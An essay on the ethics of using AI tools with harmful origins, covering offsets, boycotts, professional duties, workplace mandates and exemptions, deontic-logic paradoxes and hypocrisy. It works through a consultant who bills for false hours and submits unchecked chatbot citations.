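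Tante also accused Doctorow of a double standard for refusing to open an account on the social network Bluesky. Doctorow objects to terms of service that would permanently take away some of his rights, which partly answers the charge, since people can refuse a bad contract without holding any view about tainted tools. Doctorow had blamed purity culture on neoliberalism, and brennan.day's *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* asks whether the same ideology didn't also help OpenAI and its rivals raise billions of dollars.

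Even if tante wins the argument about purity, Doctorow's own use of AI to proofread is hard to fault. He pays no AI company, sends it no data, uses very little electricity and takes no work from a paid proofreader, though he mentions, a little guiltily, that volunteers who enjoy finding his typos now have fewer to find. This defence would not cover an office that used the same software to replace its copy-editors.

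Hong, whose first language is Korean, raises a difficulty that critics who write in English can easily miss. Ordinary machine translation lost the nuances of tante's essay, and tante had apparently set up his site to feed nonsense to AI scrapers, so Hong copied the essay by hand and gave it to a language model. Refusing AI is easier for a fluent English speaker than for someone who needs it to follow the debate, so people who can easily refuse it should be slow to demand that others do.

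### Paying for the damage

Carbon offsetting looks like a compromise between using a tool and refusing it. The user pays someone else to prevent or remove as many emissions as the tool causes. The philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that people who offset properly satisfy their duty not to harm others through their emissions. He reasoned that carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne prevented in Kenya cancels out a tonne emitted in Virginia, and nobody is harmed.

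Offsets that work are hard to find. Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed projects that had issued about a fifth of all carbon credits, and found in 2024 that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. Some projects, for example, protected forests that nobody was going to cut down. A programmer who runs coding agents all day causes about 225 kilograms of emissions a year. At a success rate of 16%, the programmer would have to buy credits for about 1,400 kilograms (225 ÷ 0.16) to expect to cancel them, which would cost only about $14 at $10 a tonne. But 16% is an average, and buying more credits from a worthless project achieves nothing. It is safer to pay more for well-documented projects, or to use less electricity.

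The consultant's prompts cause less than a kilogram of emissions a year, so offsetting them is barely worth the time. Buying offsets also doesn't settle the whole matter, because they deal only with emissions, the harm that is easiest to price. A credit from a wind farm doesn't clean the air beside a gas turbine in Memphis, and a gift to a writers' charity doesn't give any author the chance to refuse permission.

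### Pressure from many customers

Doctorow is right that careful shopping is a poor substitute for politics, but organised customers have sometimes forced companies to change. In 2009 the clothing company Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras soon after its workers formed a union. Russell made clothes with university logos, and student campaigners persuaded nearly 100 American universities to end or suspend its licences. Before the year ended, Russell agreed to open a new factory and rehire the 1,200 workers.

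The universities made a specific demand that Russell could meet, and an independent organisation had investigated the factory. Russell also needed the universities' cooperation, because it couldn't legally sell Harvard sweatshirts without Harvard's permission. De Fine Licht's suggestion that universities put joint pressure on AI companies is promising, but they would have less power, since an AI company doesn't need any university's logo. They could still offer large contracts on the condition that labellers receive decent pay and an audit confirms it.

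Consumer boycotts can also work, though usually slowly. California's table-grape growers signed contracts with the farm workers' union in 1970, after a strike of nearly five years and a national boycott. The sociologist Brayden King found that boycotts succeed mostly through news coverage that damages a company's reputation, rather than by reducing its sales. This is encouraging for critics of AI, because even many cancelled subscriptions may not hurt a company's revenue. It also means that someone who cancels without telling anyone contributes very little to a boycott.

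Software companies have quickly met customers' demands when doing so cost little. In August 2023, customers protested against terms that seemed to let Zoom, the video-call company, train AI on their calls. Within days Zoom promised not to train AI on their audio, video or chats without consent, and it later dropped the idea. Retraining a model without pirated books would cost a company much more, so companies would probably resist that demand more.

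Unions have won some of the clearest rules so far. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios can't require writers to use AI software, and must tell them if any material they're given came from AI. Writers who want to use AI still can if the studio agrees. The agreement doesn't address how AI companies obtain their data.

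Bargaining of this kind doesn't require every participant to give up the tool first, and people who use it every day may know best what to ask for. But a supplier has little reason to listen to customers who will obviously never leave, so a group that wants to negotiate should test an alternative and be prepared to switch.

### What refusal costs a client

A professional who refuses a tool may be making a decision for the people they serve. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with over 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than those using the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. A radiologist who refused such a system on principle would be asking patients to bear a serious risk for the sake of the radiologist's conscience. An objection to training AI on pirated novels might not apply to such a system, because a model trained on mammograms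 need not have used them.

Courts have long held that professionals can be negligent for failing to use a good tool. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed storm warnings that would have led them to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. In 1932 an appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a device. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 similarly allows that lawyers may one day have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently.

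When the only issue is money, the client can usually decide. Suppose a lawyer who charges $200 an hour could draft a document in 75 minutes with AI or in five hours without it. The client would pay $250 or $1,000. A lawyer who refuses AI and says nothing charges the client an extra $750 for a principle the client may not share. The lawyer could explain the choice in advance, charge the lower fee, or recommend a colleague. Some clients will gladly pay for work done without AI, especially if they worry about confidentiality.

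Professionals who work for public services need a stronger reason to refuse a tool that makes their work safer, because the people they serve often can't go elsewhere. A patient in a screening programme doesn't choose the radiologist, and a resident who depends on the council can't hire another consultant to review its services. A professional who does refuse should arrange for somebody else to do the work.

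### When an employer insists

Many employees can't choose freely. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Such a rule is bad even for people who don't object to AI, because it rewards waste. An engineer who saves energy by giving an agent less text to reread could miss the token target.

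People who refuse to use a tool can lose their jobs. *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* (Puri, 2026) reports that the head of the software company IgniteTech replaced 80% of its staff after workers resisted AI. That seems to be an extreme case. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) cites Gallup data showing that 62% of laid-off workers didn't use AI, but only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their job. People who don't use AI may be more likely to work in companies or occupations that are cutting staff for other reasons.

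Two American employees obtained exemptions from using AI at work in 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*). Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, received hers in May after raising religious, environmental and ethical objections. In September the University of Kentucky granted one to David Durman, a research administrator who argued that using generative AI conflicts with his humanist beliefs. Nobody had ordered Durman to use it, but he worried that somebody eventually would. He doesn't have to use AI for his own work, but the university may still expect him to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through sites that rely on it. The university can also review the arrangement if his job changes.

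Both employees relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. The federal agency that enforces it also treats sincere ethical or moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as a religion. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer that refuses has had to show that the accommodation would substantially increase its costs. But *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) points out that neither case sets a legal precedent, because both employers agreed to the employees' requests. A court might well side with an employer whose programmers would take twice as long without AI.

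The law also treats similar objectors differently. An employee whose concern for data labellers is part of a humanist outlook may get an exemption, but one who was simply appalled by reading about them may not, because Title VII doesn't protect political opinions or personal preferences. In Britain, a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change can count as a protected philosophical belief under a 2009 employment tribunal ruling. Employers could act without waiting for the courts, by considering how much of a burden it would be to accommodate any sincere objection, religious or not.

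An employee who objects to a harmful tool but uses it to keep their job is less to blame than someone who chose it. The employee can still raise concerns with whoever buys the software, or ask a union to negotiate a right to refuse.

The design of software can also leave people with less choice. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples, from 53 programs, of designs that push people towards AI features. Notion, an app for notes and documents, gave nearly a third of a toolbar to such features. WhatsApp made the search bar for finding contacts also send questions to its chatbot, and Snapchat kept its chatbot at the top of the list of conversations, where users couldn't remove it. The examples were ones the researchers and their contacts had noticed, so they don't show how common such designs are. Someone who starts a chatbot by accident while looking for a colleague's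 phone number has hardly chosen to use AI. A firm that chooses its staff's software has more control, and can ask the supplier for a version with these features turned off.

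## Does using a harmful tool excuse other ethical lapses?

Many professionals who dislike how AI companies behave still use their products, because an employer insists or the products help their clients. The council's consultant might be one of them. When the council discovers the invented citations and the padded bill, the consultant says that anyone who uses a chatbot is already doing wrong, so these other lapses hardly matter. Several serious arguments lead to a similar conclusion, even though the consultant's reply sounds like a feeble excuse.

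### Already compromised

Some standards can be broken only once. A surgeon's glove that has touched a door handle is no longer sterile, and touching a table afterwards makes little difference. If professional integrity is like this, a consultant who has used a harmful tool has no integrity left to protect. The old saying "might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb" applies the same reasoning to punishment, since a thief who already faces death for stealing a lamb risks nothing more by stealing a sheep.

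In 1954, the logician Arthur Prior described a version of this reasoning in Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as Hansen explains in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*. Von Wright took "doing A commits you to doing B" to mean "it ought to be the case that you either don't do A or do B". If you ought not to do A, then it also ought to be the case that you either don't do A or do B, whatever B is. Under this definition, stealing commits a thief to adultery, and using a forbidden chatbot commits the consultant to padding the bill.

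Von Wright took this seriously enough to change his theory. Hansen thinks the formula is harmless if "ought" refers only to what is necessary to meet every demand that applies to a person. A thief can no longer meet every demand, whether or not they commit adultery. But that gives them no reason to commit adultery, because meeting most demands is still better than meeting none. Similarly, the consultant can no longer say they met all their duties, but unlike a glove, which has only one job, they can still meet their duties to the council.

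Almost everyone who works with a computer uses minerals from badly run mines. If one such connection with a harmful industry excused later lapses, clients could not object to fraud by an accountant who used a computer.

### The larger harm

A second argument is that two false citations are trivial compared with the harm AI companies have done. These companies have taken millions of books without permission and left some data labellers traumatised, and their data centres cause large emissions. On this view, a council that complains about the citations is objecting to a minor offence while ignoring much more serious ones.

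This excuse compares the harm done by a whole industry with the lapses of one person. If the chatbot saved 20 hours and the consultant billed for them anyway at $150 an hour, the false part of the bill is $3,000, while a full year of the consultant's prompts does about 17 cents of climate damage. Nobody can put a convincing price on the wrongs to authors and labellers, but one subscriber contributes very little to those either. The consultant can't count the whole industry's harm to make the citations look minor, then count only a negligible share of it when somebody objects to the chatbot.

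A large buyer's share of the upstream harm might be bigger than the lapse, but the lapse still wrongs someone else. The consultant owes it to the council to check the references, bill truthfully and mention the chatbot. The council can waive these duties, or complain and demand its money back if the consultant breaks them. The authors have a separate complaint, which doesn't replace the council's even if the harm to them is greater.

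Philosophers disagree about when many weaker claims outweigh a stronger one. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) discusses the view that we must sometimes add up the weaker claims and must sometimes refuse to. This debate concerns choices between people when we can't help them all. The consultant faces no such choice, because leaving the references unchecked doesn't save significant electricity or pay any data labellers.

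The size of a wrong does matter when setting priorities. The police officer should deal with the robbery first, and a regulator with one inspector might reasonably investigate an AI company's labour practices before a consultant's invoices. Someone judging the consultant's whole life might also give the larger wrong more weight. None of this makes the invoice accurate or entitles the consultant to send it.

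### Condemning one wrong and ignoring another

The consultant could also accuse the council of inconsistency. The council objects to being billed without its honest consent, but accepts a chatbot whose makers took books without asking. The consultant could argue that we should judge similar cases the same way, so if taking the books was acceptable, taking the council's money was too.

If the two cases are alike, at least one of the council's judgements is wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which. Most of us are far surer that false billing is wrong than that AI training is acceptable, so we should reconsider the training first, and might end up condemning both.

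The consultant alone wrote the bill, knew that the hours were false, and took money from a client who relied on them. But the consultant had no part in deciding how to train the model, and reasonable people disagree about whether that training wronged anyone. A council that uses chatbots itself may be hypocritical and have less right to complain, but the bill would still be false.

### When the tool or the employer makes a lapse likely

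The consultant's best argument may be that almost anyone in the same position would have made the same mistake. A chatbot produces fluent text with plausible references, which makes it easy to stop looking for errors. An employer who has bought the software may also shorten every deadline. By making this argument instead of blaming the tool, the consultant accepts that they should have checked and asks for leniency because checking was hard.

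Some leniency is fair, but only for lapses that the pressure explains. A consultant can miss a false reference because a chatbot's draft is fluent, but that fluency doesn't explain billing 60 hours for 40 hours of work. A quota for billable hours might explain the bill, and then the employer would deserve much of the blame for it, though not for the consultant's silence about the chatbot.

A predictable temptation is also a reason to take precautions. Someone whose medicine makes them drowsy should arrange not to drive after taking it. A consultant who knows that chatbots invent references, and who has noticed their own habit of skimming at the end of the day, can look up the references in the morning.

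### What should wrongdoers do next?

Even if the consultant is right that using the chatbot was wrong, they still have to decide what to do about the references and the bill. A contrary-to-duty obligation is what a person ought to do given that they are already breaking another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples. You shouldn't hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise. You should return library books on time, but if you don't, you must pay the fine. These obligations matter because most people neglect their duties from time to time.

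Wrongdoing can create new duties as well as violate existing ones, sometimes for people other than the wrongdoer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out that a parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night, a duty that wouldn't exist if nobody had ever stolen or murdered.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that obligations of this kind are surprisingly hard to express in logic. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject, give his example:

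1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four sentences could easily be true. But in standard deontic logic they contradict each other, because the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

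The consultant's case has the same structure if using the chatbot is wrong. The consultant ought not to use it. If they don't use it, they ought not to say in the report that they did. If they do use it, they ought to say so. They do use it. It seems to follow that they both ought and ought not to disclose the chatbot in the report.

James Forrester published a sharper version in 1984, known as the paradox of gentle murder. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

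1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Anyone who murders gently commits murder, and whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The first two sentences seem plainly right, since a murderer who also tortures the victim does something worse. But the conclusion contradicts the first sentence. Someone could similarly argue from "if you use the chatbot, use it honestly" to "you ought to use the chatbot".

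Philosophers haven't agreed on where the argument fails. Joaquin thinks it is badly formulated, because obligations apply to instructions such as "stop", not to statements that somebody does something. Other philosophers reject the rule in step 5.

### Ranking the options

Another solution makes it especially clear what the consultant should do. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 proposed ranking possible outcomes from best to worst. As McNamara and Prakken explain, "you ought to do B, given A" is true if you do B in all the best outcomes where A is true.

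If using the chatbot is wrong, and we leave aside dishonest reports written by hand, the ranking is:

1. No use: the consultant writes an honest report without the chatbot.
2. Honest use: the consultant uses the chatbot, checks the draft, says so, and bills for the hours worked.
3. Dishonest use: the consultant uses the chatbot, skips the checks, hides it and pads the bill.

The best outcome is that the consultant doesn't use the chatbot, so they ought not to use it. If they do use it, the best remaining outcome is that they use it honestly, so they ought to be honest. These obligations don't contradict each other, because the first comes from comparing all the outcomes and the second from comparing only those in which the consultant uses the chatbot.

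This also stops Forrester's argument at step 4. Smith ought to be gentle given that he murders Jones, but we can't drop the condition and conclude that he simply ought to murder gently. The ranking also avoids an odd result of some other solutions, in which a person ought both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.

One problem with this solution is that it seems natural to tell Jones, who isn't going, that he ought not to say he is coming, without adding "given that you aren't going". Some philosophers therefore say that a duty expires once it is too late to keep it, and that any duty conditional on breaking it then becomes unconditional. McNamara and Prakken object that this doesn't help with gentle murder, where the killing and the gentleness happen at the same time. But it works quite well for the consultant's bill. If they used the chatbot on Tuesday, they can't change that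 on Friday, when they can only choose whether to bill truthfully.

A little algebra shows why the harm of the tool seems irrelevant to that choice. Let b be the benefit of the report, u the upstream harm and l the harm done by the lapses. Then:

value of honest use = b − u

value of dishonest use = b − u − l

Dishonest use of the chatbot is worse than honest use by l, however large u is. This is still true if using the chatbot is permissible, in which case honest use may be as good as writing by hand, or better.

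### Optional work

Contrary-to-duty obligations apply when someone has already done wrong. But many choices are optional, and in 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case suggesting that even an optional act can be done wrongly, though people sometimes think otherwise. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children with exactly the same injury.

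If you could save one child or two, but would lose both arms either way, it seems permissible to save neither, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. It seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other too would require no further sacrifice. Together these judgements seem to imply that you ought to save neither child rather than only one, which would be strange, because morality would then discourage you from saving a child's life. Horton called this the all or nothing problem.

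In Horton's solution, what you ought to do depends on what you are willing to do. If you aren't willing to lose your arms, you may save neither. If you are willing, you ought to save both, and if you won't do that, you ought at least to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that being willing to make a sacrifice for others would then make it obligatory, so nobody who made one would have gone beyond their duty. Scrooges would also seem to have less demanding duties than generous people.

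Pummer's own solution uses conditional permissions. If you aren't going to save both children, you are permitted to save one, though saving only one is still wrong compared with saving both. To defend this, Pummer describes a choice between two buttons. Either button saves a hundred children and drops you into a pit of burning coals, but only one also saves another child's foot. It would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die.

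Suppose the consultant offers to write a free report for a village that can't afford one. They don't have to do this, because it will take a week. But once they have decided to spend the week, checking the references takes only a few more minutes, so they ought to do it. The fact that the village would otherwise have no report does not excuse invented sources.

A consultant who won't check the references in an important report should not send it, or should at least include a clear warning. Saving one child is much better than saving none, but an unreliable report could be worse than no report if the village closes its clinic because of it. In another of Pummer's examples, which fits this case better, you may say something nice or say nothing, but if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing.

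### Do wrongs simply add up?

A serious objection to the algebra is that it assumes the lapses do the same amount of harm, l, whether or not the tool is harmful. Kagan (1988) attacked this kind of assumption in *The additive fallacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes him defining it as the view that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of each factor.

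Kagan criticized an argument by James Rachels. In Rachels' example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan replied that a difference might matter in one pair of cases and not in another. If killing seems much worse in a second pair, Rachels' method would show both that killing is worse and that it isn't. Kagan also asked why moral factors should combine by addition, rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

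Moral factors often do seem to interact. A surgeon's cut and an attacker's cut may be equally deep, but the patient's consent changes the moral meaning of the cut rather than adding a separate benefit to an assault. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses an example based on Kant's ethics, in which it may be better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. If so, happiness has no fixed value that we can add to any life.

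Brown defends a more careful kind of addition. The simplest rule, that the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values, fails because combining a fact with itself gives the same fact. Its value would then have to equal twice itself, which is possible only if the value is zero. Brown's version avoids counting anything twice and is compatible with Kant's view about happiness. But it puts almost no limit on how we value whole situations, so it can't support the algebra.

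The consultant could therefore claim that using a harmful tool makes the other lapses matter less morally. We can write this as b − u − (m × l), where m is a multiplier that depends on the circumstances. For the excuse to work, m must be close to zero for anyone who has used a chatbot.

Kagan's argument shows that m could differ from one, but not that it is close to zero here. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), Kagan says that we have to work out how moral factors interact as well as decide which ones matter. The consultant therefore has to explain why the treatment of a data labeller in Nairobi makes it less important that a council pays for work nobody did. It is hard to think of an explanation. The council loses the same $3,000, hasn't consented, and trusted the consultant just as much. If we compare the two courses of action as wholes, without adding anything up, honest use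 still looks much better than dishonest use.

### Duress, ignorance and necessity

Duress can excuse a lapse if we couldn't reasonably expect the person to resist the threat. Suppose the head of the consultant's firm threatens to fire the consultant, who has a sick child and no savings, unless they pad the bill. Padding the bill still wrongs the council, but the consultant deserves much less blame, and the head of the firm deserves a lot. If the head of the firm only threatens to fire the consultant for refusing to use the chatbot, the threat may excuse using it, but it doesn't excuse padding the bill.

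Blameless ignorance also excuses only some lapses. If someone had planted a convincing fake paper in a respected library catalogue, a consultant who looked it up and cited it would have a good excuse for the citation. They wouldn't have one for overstating their hours on the bill, because they knew how long they had worked.

Necessity works differently, because it can make an act permissible. Imagine a river is rising and the council needs, within the hour, a list of the care homes in its path. The consultant has a chatbot compile one from public documents, and there is no time to check every address. If the council would otherwise have nothing, the consultant is justified in sending the list unchecked, but not in hiding that it is unchecked, since a warning takes ten seconds to write and helps the council decide which homes to phone first.

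An emergency doesn't justify every way of dealing with it. *The Limits of Self-Defense* treats proportionality as a limit on arguments that an act is the lesser evil. For example, killing a bystander as a side effect of protecting someone else can be disproportionate. Keeping a struggling firm open for another week also wouldn't justify padding the council's bill, because the firm could ask for a loan or an advance and has no right to the council's money.

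People can also create their own emergencies. If the consultant wastes a month and starts the report on the last night, they may have no time to check it properly. They should then ask for an extension or send the draft with a warning, but they are still to blame for being in that position, just as someone who provokes a fight in order to hit back can't simply plead self-defence.

In each of these cases, the lapse was hard to avoid, hard to recognise or better than the alternatives. The harm a chatbot caused before it reached the consultant does not make the consultant's lapse any of these.

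### Bad work makes the tool harder to defend

The consultant's lapses weaken the justification for using a tool with some harmful effects, which is that its benefits outweigh them. A report that the council can't rely on may have no benefit, and if the council has to pay someone to redo it, b is negative. In either case, no benefit outweighs the climate damage, even though that damage is only 17 cents.

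This matters more for heavy users. A programmer who runs coding agents all day causes about $43 of climate damage a year, which good software could easily justify. If the programmer never tests the code and the team has to throw it away, the electricity was wasted.

The padded bill also weakens the case for using the chatbot. The chatbot's main benefit was saving 20 hours. An honest consultant could have passed that saving on to the council or used the time to interview more residents. This consultant billed for the hours anyway, keeping the benefit by deceiving the council, and so can't use it to justify the chatbot's emissions.

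Suppose a consultant knows that if they use a chatbot to draft a report, they won't bother to check the draft. Philosophers disagree about whether they should still use it. Possibilists think we should take the first step of the best course open to us, even if we will later fail to finish it. On their view, the consultant should use the chatbot if using it and checking the draft is the best course. Actualists think we should consider what we will really do, so this consultant should write the report by hand. Both views can condemn the failure to check, because the consultant could have checked the draft.

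### Does honest work excuse the tool?

The converse argument is that a consultant who checks everything, discloses using the chatbot and bills to the minute has done nothing wrong. This is partly right, because careful work makes the benefits real, and even a modest benefit outweighs the climate damage from a few thousand short prompts.

But treating the council carefully and honestly doesn't make up for wrongs to anyone else. If a plumber does excellent work with stolen tools, the householder has no complaint about the pipes, but the tools' owner still wants them back. Similarly, if AI companies' mistreatment of data labellers doesn't remove the council's complaint, then the consultant's good treatment of the council doesn't remove the labellers' complaint either. A large enough benefit may still make it permissible to use the chatbot. In Rabbi Polak's view, most religious authorities would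 likewise allow a surgeon to use Pernkopf's atlas to help save a life.

Honesty does help if the consultant discloses the chatbot in advance, because the council can then refuse it or ask what the supplier pays its labellers. A council that agrees to the chatbot also takes on some responsibility for using it, but can't consent on behalf of the authors or the labellers.

### The council report

The consultant's conduct in the council case has four parts, and we should judge each separately. We can first assume that using the chatbot was wrong because of how the company treated authors and workers.

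- **Using the chatbot.** The consultant did wrong, but deserves only a little blame. They contributed very little to the harm and didn't share the company's aims. They would deserve more blame if they had known about the mistreatment and could easily have used a better tool.
- **The citations.** Failing to check was a separate wrong. It would have taken a few minutes, and the consultant had no emergency and no good reason to trust the draft. They were careless rather than deceitful, but the council might have made a serious decision on false evidence.
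- **The bill.** This is the worst of the four. The consultant knew the hours were false and expected the council to pay for them. Nobody threatened them, and they could have written down the true figure with no extra work.
- **The silence.** The consultant denied the council a chance to object to spending its money on a tool with a harmful origin. The silence also helped to hide the false hours, since a council that knew about the chatbot might have asked how long the report really took.

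The consultant should now tell the council what happened, correct the report, repay the $3,000 and stop using the chatbot. Using the chatbot was wrong to begin with, but that doesn't excuse the consultant from any of these duties.

If using the chatbot was permissible because its benefits outweigh the consultant's small share of the harm, the consultant needs no excuse for using it, but still needs one for using it to produce work that the council can't trust. The verdicts on the citations and the bill stay the same. The silence is somewhat less serious, because the consultant wasn't hiding a wrong done to authors and workers. It might not have been wrong at all if the contract had left the choice of software to the consultant, but the bill would still have had to be accurate. In this case, the consultant may go on using the chatbot, but still owes the council a corrected report and $3,000.

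## Can people who use harmful tools criticise others?

The consultant's third reply was "you use it too, so you cannot object". Suppose the complaint about the report comes from a council officer who drafts letters with the same chatbot. If the consultant could show that the two papers exist, the complaint would be false and the officer would have to withdraw it. Pointing out that the officer uses a chatbot doesn't show that the papers exist, and at most shows that the officer is the wrong person to complain.

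### True criticism from the wrong person

Philosophers call the reply "you do it too" a tu quoque, Latin for "you too". It is a fallacy if the speaker uses it to show that a criticism is false. For example, a doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking is harmful.

The broadcaster Natasha Devon met this argument in August 2026, after a clip of her complaining on the British radio station LBC about AI-generated pictures drew nearly a million views. Many commenters told her that nobody may talk about the water AI wastes unless they are vegan, because beef and dairy use more (Devon, 2026, *My Week*). Devon doesn't eat beef or drink cow's milk, but her diet makes no difference to how much water data centres use.

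Devon replies that demanding "perfect activists" encourages apathy. Nobody can live without a carbon footprint, so people who accept the demand may stop thinking about the subject. This is a good reason not to make the demand, but it doesn't settle whether someone who wastes a lot of water has the right to blame others for wasting a little.

### Why hypocrites might lose the right to blame

The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, gives the example of a priest who preaches about the sanctity of marriage but has an affair. We can condemn the affair, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with the hypocrisy. A gap between words and actions can't be the whole answer because, as Isserow and Klein point out, people often change their minds about moral issues and sometimes give in to weakness.

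In 2010, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued that hypocritical blame denies the equal standing of persons. Being blamed is unpleasant, and everyone has an interest in avoiding it. People who blame others for something commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites expose others to blame without examining themselves, as if their own interest in avoiding it counted for more. In his view, this gives the person they blame a complaint against them.

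Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller gave a related argument in 2018, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Hypocrites tend to blame others for breaking a rule but not to blame themselves for breaking it, and nothing justifies the difference.
2. They therefore implicitly reject the idea that people are equal under that rule.
3. The right to blame people for breaking the rule depends on that equality.
4. So hypocrites forfeit the right to blame others for breaking it.

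On this account, the fault lies in the critic's uneven disposition, so a critic could lose the right to blame before criticising anyone. But the critic loses that right only for the rule in question, so the unfaithful priest may have no right to blame other adulterers but can still blame a burglar.

One difficulty for both accounts is the person who blames themselves harshly for using a chatbot but never blames anyone else for it. This person also treats people unequally, yet if they criticised a colleague, it would be odd for the colleague to answer "what right have you?" Unequal treatment seems to matter mainly when it favours the critic.

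Macalester Bell argued in 2013 that hypocrites don't lose their standing to blame. Their blame can still be deserved, and it can still make the wrongdoer think again. Bell also noted that people who blame others in petty or arrogant ways aren't thought to lose the right to blame. Fritz and Miller answer that petty people are at fault but don't reject the equality on which that right depends. Other philosophers doubt that hypocrisy is a distinct wrong. Carey (2024) cites Bartel's view that every case is either deception or akrasia (weakness of will). Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, finds serious objections to all the usual explanations, including Wallace's.

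If Bell is right, using the tool never removes a critic's right to complain. If Wallace or Fritz and Miller are right, it sometimes does, and the consultant may then refuse to answer to that critic but must still answer to everyone else.

### Critics who admit their own use

Some critics of AI include themselves in the criticism. Cottica (2026) writes that he feels bad about using AI because of the environmental damage data centres do, and tries to use it sparingly. He asks whether he is doing enough or just being self-serving. A critic like this doesn't claim an exemption, so neither Wallace's account nor Fritz and Miller's gives much reason to silence him. He may keep using AI because he is weak-willed or because he needs it for his job.

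A critic who condemns AI in public and secretly uses it to write the condemnation is in a much worse position. Hiding the habit protects the critic from the blame they direct at others and deceives the audience. A March 2026 essay in Public Seminar calls using a chatbot to generate a memoir gross, and "grosser if you lie about it". The essay also warns that shaming writers for using AI probably leads more of them to hide it, and argues that openness is the least readers should demand.

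Admitting a fault is easy, though. Someone could say "I'm as guilty as anyone" and keep attacking colleagues without changing anything. For the admission to restore much standing, the critic should accept the same blame from others and make some effort to improve. The admission should also affect the critic's tone, since a person who can't give up a tool knows how hard it is to do so.

### Jeans, golf and a machine that wastes water

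Many replies to AI's critics depend on comparisons with other products. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, the former physics teacher Andy Masley says that making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million chatbot prompts, and making a sheet of paper takes as much as 2,550. Others say that the American AI industry uses about as much water as the country's golf courses. In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) asks whether people who wear jeans and tolerate golf are hypocrites if they criticise AI.

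Boyd imagines a product called the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water to spin a wheel. The wheel does nothing, although some people enjoy watching it. Boyd expects readers to call it a waste whether it uses one gallon a day, a hundred or a thousand. An owner couldn't defend it by pointing out that other entertainments use more water.

Chatbots do more than spin a wheel, as Boyd accepts, but a critic may think that the AI industry produces too little of value to justify its water use and that clothes are worth the water they take. This isn't hypocrisy, because the critic is applying the same standard to both products.

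Boyd sees a problem with this answer, because people buy far more clothes than they need and golf meets no practical need. He replies that if ordinary consumption took away our right to criticise, we could criticise only the most extreme environmental damage, which seems too strict. Someone who has just bought jeans can still object when a neighbour leaves a tap running. Boyd concludes that the charge of hypocrisy assumes AI is worth the water it uses, so the charge does not apply to critics who reject or even question that assumption.

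He is right about a critic who sincerely thinks AI is worthless and buys only clothes they wear. If AI turns out to be valuable, this critic is mistaken but not a hypocrite. On Fritz and Miller's account, people lose the right to blame others only if nothing justifies treating themselves differently from others, and this critic at least has a reason for doing so.

A critic of AI's water use can look like a hypocrite even if AI is useless. Suppose they blame a colleague for wasting water on a chatbot but shrug off ten T-shirts of their own that they have never worn and admit were a waste. At Masley's figure of 1.3 million prompts per shirt, the shirts wasted as much water as 13 million prompts use. Even if the critic rejects AI's value, they still have to defend the shirts or accept some blame for them.

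Masley also replies in his essay that the amount of water is too small to matter even if AI is useless. He estimates that a prompt uses about 2 millilitres, including the water that power stations use. At that rate, Boyd's smallest machine, which uses a gallon a day, would use as much water as about 1,900 prompts. The council's consultant sends 50 prompts a day, which use about 100 millilitres, less than a small glass of wine. Masley compares worrying about this to removing drops of water from a pan with a pipette before cooking. Boyd can still say that the water is wasted, but such a small waste would justify very little blame.

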